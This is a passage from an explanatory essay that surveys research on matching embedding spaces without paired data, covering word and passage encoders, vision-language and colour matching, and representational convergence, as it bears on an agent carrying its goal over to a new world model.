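| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

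These accuracies are out of date, but the pattern of failures is still informative. The method translated Estonian into Finnish with 30% accuracy, so it could handle either language when paired with a similar one. It failed even for English and Spanish when one set of embeddings was trained on parliamentary proceedings and the other on medical documents, or when the two sets were produced by different algorithms. An agent's old and new models may easily differ in both training data and learning algorithm.

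Søgaard and colleagues blame the assumption that the two spaces are nearly isomorphic. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting graphs. In ten samples of common English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one pair of graphs was isomorphic. Translation into Spanish worked anyway, so an exact isomorphism isn't necessary. A looser measure of the graphs' similarity correlated with translation accuracy at about 0.89 across eight language pairs. But they used a dictionary to choose the words for this measure, so an agent couldn't calculate it the same way before translating.

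Some of the failures were due to the search. In about one run in ten, the method did as well on Finnish, Greek and Estonian as on Turkish, so the structure did contain enough information for a partial match. Using vectors with fewer dimensions also helped with these three languages, and *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) found that this makes the neighbour graphs of two languages more alike. *IsoVec* (2022) instead trained embeddings to be more isomorphic, which made it possible to map spaces where earlier methods had failed. Designers could likewise train a new world model to resemble the old one, although this might prevent it from correcting the old one's mistakes.

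### Translating whole passages

Newer experiments use text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, a method that translates between encoders through a shared space. They trained it on a million passages from each encoder, with no passage in both sets. As in the word experiments, discriminators push the translated vectors to look like real ones. Three further penalties apply if

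- a vector changes when it goes into the shared space and back,
- a vector changes when the system translates it to the other encoder and back, or
- translation changes the similarities between vectors.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by checking whether the real vector closest to it came from the same passage. They used 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 for everything else. The table covers encoders built on different underlying networks, and translations to and from CLIP, which was trained on both pictures and text.

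| Test | Range of accuracy across encoder pairs |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP | 0–72% |

The table leaves out encoders built on the same network because their vectors matched at least 99% of the time on the first test with no translation.

Average cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether translations identified the right passages. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec's translations had an average similarity of 0.87 to the right vectors and identified 95% of the passages, while a rival method scored 0.85 and identified almost none. An agent that accepted any translation with a high average similarity could therefore accept one that confused nearly every state with another.

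Jha and colleagues also ran a test that resembles pulling back a goal. They compared each translated vector with the target encoder's vectors for a list of labels, such as topics or diseases. For tweets, the closest label was right 24% to 37% of the time, about as often as without translation. For medical records, at least one of the ten closest labels was right 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% without translation.

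Training was also unreliable. With a fixed training budget, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy between unrelated encoders, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several starts. An agent would need to recognise the best one without knowing the right pairs.

In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) repeated the main experiment with a simpler method that matched or outperformed vec2vec on almost every pair, with 96% to 100% accuracy. The simpler method needed 60,000 passages and under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took days on a graphics card. Dar used vec2vec's published figures for the comparison and did not rerun it, so the results are independent evidence that the spaces match, but not a check of the original system.

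Dar's program sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and calculates the similarities between cluster centres, $S^A$ for one encoder and $S^B$ for the other. It then looks for the pairing $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

Suppose both encoders have clusters for sport, music and medicine, with similarities of 0.5 between sport and music, 0.2 between sport and medicine, and 0.1 between music and medicine. If we count each pair of clusters once, the correct matching scores $0.5^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$. Swapping music and medicine scores $0.5\times0.2+0.2\times0.5+0.1^2=0.21$. If the three similarities were equal, all six matchings would tie.

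The program repeats the clustering 30 times and describes every passage by its similarities to the matched centres. It uses these descriptions to find approximate partners, fits a rotation to the pairs, and refines it much as Conneau and colleagues did. Both encoders' passages came from the same collection, so one would expect the clusters to correspond. Søgaard and colleagues' results with mismatched texts suggest that using the same collection may matter a great deal.

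### Matching pictures to words

Matching pictures to text is a harder test because the two networks receive different kinds of input. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, studied 33 vision models and 27 language models. They averaged each model's vectors for a category, such as "cat", and looked for the pairing that best preserved the similarities between categories. This is the same kind of problem as Dar's cluster matching, and no efficient exact method is known for it in general. Even a commercial solver failed with fewer than 30 categories, so they developed an approximate solver.

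Many of the matches were better than chance, but accuracy varied greatly with the choice of categories. Schnaus and colleagues therefore developed a way to select sets of categories that are likely to match well. An agent can't choose its categories so freely, because its goal already depends on particular ones.

They also found that shuffling the correct pairs steadily reduced the measured agreement between vision and language models, but the same happened with networks that had random weights. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the inputs or the design of the networks, and that part doesn't show that they have learned the same concepts.

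*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) tested seven vision models and three language models and consistently recovered the coarse structure of the match, even when the pictures and text came from different datasets. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives an idea of how coarse such a match can be. For a match recovered on COCO, a collection of captioned pictures, the true partner ranked behind 15% of the candidates on average, compared with 0.06% for CLIP. With 5,000 candidates, that would put an average of 750 wrong answers ahead of the right one, compared with three for CLIP. A coarse match might be enough for a goal about animals in general, but not for one about a particular species.

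### Colours and materials

Similarity judgements also allow a comparison between people and language models. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) matched 93 colours without using their labels, by means of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares distances within each set. It found correspondences between people with typical colour vision and language models, but not between these people and simple colour-space models.

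The match depends on irregularities in the similarities. If the 93 colours were evenly spaced around a wheel, every rotation and reflection would preserve the distances between them, so 186 pairings would fit equally well, much as with the ring of four cells. If no rearrangement of the colours preserves all the similarities, only one pairing fits perfectly.

Small differences between representations can make the matching fail. In the published version, the similarities judged by people with red-green colour deficiency had a correlation of 0.67 with GPT-4's and 0.57 with those of people with typical colour vision. But the method correctly matched only one of the 93 colours (1.08%) in the first comparison and seven (7.53%) in the second, and random pairing would get one right on average. The correlations are high because the researchers calculated them with each colour already paired with itself.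 So two models can agree fairly well when the correct pairs are given, but not well enough for an agent to find those pairs itself.

*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* describes a similar experiment on materials, which compared people's visual judgements with their verbal descriptions. The two matched more coarsely, by broad category but not item by item.

### Do representations converge?

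In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that more capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world even if their architecture, data and type of input differ. If it is true, translation should become easier as models improve. Jha and colleagues defend a stronger but narrower version, which claims that the translation is learnable without paired examples but covers only networks with the same objective and type of input.

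The evidence depends on the measure of similarity. A common one gives both models the same $n$ items and compares each item's $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k},$$

where $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours in model $A$. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported similarity scores are too high. The scores depend on a network's width even when there is no real relationship, and searching many layers for the best match inflates them further. Comparing each score with what chance would produce corrects for both effects. After this correction, they found little evidence that overall arrangements converge, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *What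 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also measures global structure, by comparing the shortest sets of links that join all the items. Larger models had more of these links in common, but the trend was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match closely.

Agreement between neighbours is much less useful for translation without pairs. Suppose two models each sort events into three tight clusters, for helping people, harming people and the weather, and every cluster has the same internal pattern. The neighbour measure gives a perfect score to the correct pairing, but also to one that swaps help and harm. Only the distances between clusters could distinguish the two pairings, and the corrected evidence for convergence doesn't establish that models agree on these distances. The success of vec2vec shows that some text encoders share enough of their overall arrangement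 to be translated without pairs, but networks with different objectives or sensors may not.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even real agreement may come from spurious correlations. Without an independent criterion for what a representation refers to, two networks could agree because both rely on the same misleading feature, such as the word "happy" on pictures of smiling people.

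### Ruling out implausible translations

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask whether the communication of whales or other intelligent animals could be translated without paired examples. They don't assume that the two languages discuss related subjects or have similar structures, so their approach can't rely on near-isomorphism. Instead, it uses a prior probability distribution over plausible translations, which helps to rule out wrong translators because these tend to produce nonsense. They prove bounds on how much data is necessary for two simplified models of language and check the bounds on synthetic data. They conclude that translation may be feasible if the animals' communication is complex enough.

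A simple calculation shows how this can work. A language with ten words has $10!$, or about 3.6 million, possible one-to-one dictionaries into ten English words. Suppose each wrong dictionary turns a randomly chosen sentence into nonsense 10% of the time. After $m$ independent sentences, the expected number of wrong dictionaries that have never produced nonsense is about

$$10!\times0.9^m,$$

which falls below 0.01 after 188 sentences. A richer language helps because its messages have more ways to go wrong. If an animal has only two calls, one for food and one for danger, swapping them may produce nothing but plausible messages.

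This argument assumes that the right translator is among the candidates, that its output is plausible, and that wrong translators produce implausible output often enough. The third assumption is weakest for translators that are almost right. A dictionary that confuses two rare words will usually produce plausible output, which is tolerable in conversation but could be serious if a goal depends on one of those words.

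When an agent changes models, the new model corresponds to the whale's language and the old model to English. A map $\phi$ translates histories of new states into histories of old ones, and the old model's probabilities can serve as the prior. But the old model makes mistakes, so the right translation may look implausible under this prior. For example, the four-cell corridor model rules out some sequences of readings that the agent gets in the five-cell corridor. The prior can also assign a high probability to a wrong translation, such as one that turns wind into a ghost and produces plausible stories about creaking floorboards.

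The agent could add a prior over utility functions, as Colthurst suggested. People's writing and choices provide much evidence about which goals are plausible. A system that had learned from them might assign a low probability to its designers having wanted a full water tank when they installed a heater. Each choice that the translated goal recommends would then help test the translation, just as each translated sentence helps test a translation between languages.

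But this prior would be much weaker than one over English sentences. People have written little about what they want in situations that only the new model describes. Several goals can also be plausible at once, such as standing at the left or right end of the mirrored corridor. And a prior based on what most people want may favor a common goal over the unusual one that the designers intended.
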